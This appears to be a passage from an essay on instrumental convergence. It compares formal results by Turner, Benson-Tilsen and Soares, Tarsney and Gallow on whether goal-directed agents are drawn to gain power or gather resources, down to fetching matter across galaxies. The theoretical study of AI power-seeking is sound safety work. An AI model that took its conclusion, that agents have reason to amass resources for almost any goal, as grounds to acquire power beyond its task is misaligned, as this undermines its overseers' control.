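Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online for comment. One reader argued that his even odds apply to complete plans, while the claim people care about concerns first steps. Any two plans may be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans begin by improving technology. The reader is right, and the game with prizes is an example. Gallow had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that two biases pull in opposite directions. More plans begin with gaining power, but those plans tend to leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.

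The reader then proposed a case without either bias. Nothing is random, and improving technology makes each action ten times as large without changing the number of actions. An agent can then change part of the world by 0.1 per step instead of 0.01.

Whether this favours the improvement depends on the goals. Suppose the agent starts at position 0 on a line and has 20 steps, one of which it can use to make the improvement. It can finish in any of 41 positions without the improvement and any of 39 with it. If every ending has an independent random value, the improvement is best in 39 of 80 cases, so it brings no advantage. If the goal is instead to finish as close as possible to a target anywhere between −1 and 1, the improvement is better for three quarters of the targets, because the unimproved agent can't get farther than 0.2 from its starting point.

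A reader who objected to independence on other grounds had noticed the same assumption, and said that similar worlds should have similar values. Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural way to represent ignorance, and asked anyone who disliked it to supply a better one. The request is reasonable, but the line example suggests that the assumption isn't neutral. Under it, a world slightly different from the target is worth no more on average than any other world, which removes much of the benefit of reaching farther. Permuting rewards had the same effect on the goal about the robot's location in the street.

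### What each result needs

| Result | What it assumes about the world | What it assumes about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | one set of options contains an exact relabelled copy of another | every permutation of a goal counts equally |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | resources yield more than they cost and stay useful after transport | a fixed goal adds up separate values for regions and can use more resources |
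| Tarsney, without copies | everything possible without the resources is still possible with them | any goal that distinguishes some outcomes |
| Gallow | no complete world can result from two different actions | each world has an independent random value |

Gallow's assumption about the world is the safest at any distance, because a history in which a probe left always differs from one in which it stayed if both are described in enough detail. But this assumption alone doesn't favour gathering matter, and his assumption about goals is the least realistic of the four. Tarsney assumes the least about goals, but his strongest result requires that using a resource takes away nothing that matters for the goal.

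Of the assumptions behind results that support gathering matter, the one most likely to hold over astronomical distances is that a trip can bring back more resources than it uses. This doesn't require two galaxies to match, because a galaxy with half as many stars, or with its stars arranged differently, still supplies energy. The copy condition has to hold exactly, but a surplus can remain despite small differences. If a trip brings back a thousand times what it uses, losing half the cargo doesn't change the decision.

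The surplus also depends on distance. It is plausible between neighbouring stars and within a group of galaxies, uncertain over billions of light years, and impossible beyond the limit for return messages. Where a surplus is available, a patient agent has a reason to fetch matter for any goal that gains more from the extra matter than it loses from the trip, including a goal that concerns only the agent's home.
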